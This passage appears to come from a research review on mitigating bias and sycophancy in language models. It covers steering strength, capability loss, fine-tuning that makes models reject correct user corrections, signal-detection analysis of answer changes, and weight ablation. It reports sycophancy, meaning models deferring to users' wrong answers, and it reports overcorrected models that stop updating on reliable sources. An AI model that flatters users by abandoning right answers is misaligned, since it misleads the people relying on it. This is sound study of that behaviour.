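But the method's effect may depend little on which direction it subtracts. At a strength of 1.5, random directions did about as well as the learned ones in all eight comparisons, and slightly better in three. For judgment biases on Llama, the learned direction lowered the bias score by 0.121 and random directions lowered it by 0.111. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that almost any disturbance reduces the score if it is large enough, though they think the learned directions capture something about bias.

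Strong steering also damages the model. In a preliminary test with ten simple questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% at strengths of 1 or more. *CogBias* reports that Llama lost less than one point on 25 tests of general ability, but those tests used a strength of 0.1, at which bias fell by only 5% to 9%. The reductions of 26% or more on Llama needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. Steering Qwen against judgment biases lowered its scores by 19 points on average across the 25 tests, and by 50.5 points on a test of medical knowledge. Lower bias scores at high strengths may partly reflect this damage, because a model that no longer follows the question will also stop following the bias in it.

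### When the user is right

Sycophancy is a cleaner test of overcorrection because a user's suggestion can be right or wrong and the questions have known answers. A model trained only on wrong suggestions could learn to reject whatever the user proposes. In the consistency training of Irpan and colleagues, for example, the users preferred an incorrect answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the training examples were arithmetic problems and the user's answer was always correct. A model learns from such examples to confirm wrong answers as well.

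*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trained models still accept good corrections. The researchers took 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly and added a remark from the user tentatively proposing the correct answer. Three small models fine-tuned to disagree with false claims accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections.

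The size of the loss is uncertain because there is no figure for the same models before training. In the nearest comparison, the models were prompted to reason step by step and accepted 61% to 75%. That prompt improved their resistance to wrong suggestions only slightly or not at all, so some of this openness was probably suggestibility.

Beigi and colleagues' method, SMART, did better on both counts. It searches through many lines of reasoning and rewards steps that make the model more certain of the correct answer. Models trained this way accepted 65% to 80% of correct suggestions. When the user suggested something wrong, Qwen2.5 7B gave the right answer 50% of the time after SMART and 22% after the fine-tuning against sycophancy. The two tests used different sets of questions, so they don't give an exact *d′*, but a method that accepts more good suggestions and fewer bad ones discriminates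 better.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) reports both rates for the same questions. A model answers a multiple-choice question, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model replies before giving a final answer. Here, correcting a wrong answer counts as a hit, and abandoning a right one counts as a false alarm. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Lee's rates. A lower *c* now means that the model is more ready to change its answers.

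| Model and questions | Longest reply allowed | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, exam questions (MMLU) | 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 8B, exam questions (MMLU) | 96 tokens | 21.8% | 13.0% | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| | 1,024 tokens | 43.1% | 12.6% | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B, school science (ARC) | 96 tokens | 21.3% | 3.6% | 1.00 | 1.30 |
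| | 1,024 tokens | 49.6% | 3.6% | 1.79 | 0.90 |

With room to reason, the models changed their answers more readily and became much better at identifying which answers needed changing. Longer replies raised the rate at which Qwen3 4B abandoned right answers on the exam questions from 8.4% to 13.6%, but with those replies its accuracy was 5.7 points higher after the objection than before it. A developer who counted only abandoned right answers would miss this gain and conclude that longer replies made the model more sycophantic.

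Whether an objection helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. It raises accuracy if:

initial accuracy < *H* ÷ (*H* + *F*)

For Qwen3 4B on the exam questions, with long replies, the threshold is 43.2 ÷ (43.2 + 13.6) = 76%, above its initial accuracy of 66%. A more accurate model starts with more right answers that it could change to wrong ones, so revising its answers just as readily could lower its accuracy.

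Lee also steered Qwen3 4B toward keeping its answers. At the highest strength reported, the model never abandoned a right answer, down from 6.1% of the time before steering. But the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its overall accuracy didn't change. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only that sycophancy fell to zero. Steering the model toward keeping its right answers and changing its wrong ones could have raised accuracy by up to 6.9 points, but that requires knowing which answers are right. With an automatic estimate of which were right, the gain was at most 0.4 points. These tests used short replies and a small model, so steering might do less harm when the model can reason at length.

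### Users and reliable sources

The same trade-off appears in more capable models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopt a suggestion when it comes from the user and when it comes from a source the prompt describes as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert. For half of the questions, the model had first answered incorrectly and the suggestion was correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 looked far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting 21% of users' suggestions compared with Sonnet's 78%, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from reliable sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

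Sensitivity (*d′*) can also measure how well a model distinguishes between sources, if following a reliable source counts as a hit and following an unsupported user counts as a false alarm. Calculated this way, *d′* is 0.19 for Opus and 1.28 for Sonnet. Opus has the stricter criterion, at 0.71 compared with −1.41 for Sonnet. Because the rates combine correct and incorrect suggestions, these figures don't measure how well the models distinguish true suggestions from false ones. Opus may also have good reasons for changing its first answers less readily.

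Changes within a single model are better evidence because they don't depend on differences in what two models know. Shapira and colleagues tested prompts against sycophancy on Claude and GPT models. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet they also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. Models with larger drops in sycophancy tended to have larger drops in responsiveness to those sources, with a correlation of 0.87. Steering two small open models gave a similar result.

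In those open models, Shapira and colleagues also searched for the weights that contributed most to sycophancy and set 1,000 of them to zero, about one in every ten million weights. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new kinds of pressure from the user, and general ability barely changed. By the standards of most transfer tests, this correction generalized very well. But the models also became less likely to fix their own mistakes when a reliable source pointed to the correct answer, even though the researchers had used no examples of such sources to choose the weights.

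Repeating the sycophancy search with different examples found 70% to 85% of the same 1,000 weights. A separate search for the weights behind updating on reliable sources found about a third of them, so the two behaviors share some weights but not all. A correction might therefore reduce sycophancy without reducing updating on reliable sources. None of these interventions trained a model on both good and bad suggestions, which is the closest counterpart to giving players feedback on real news as well as fake.
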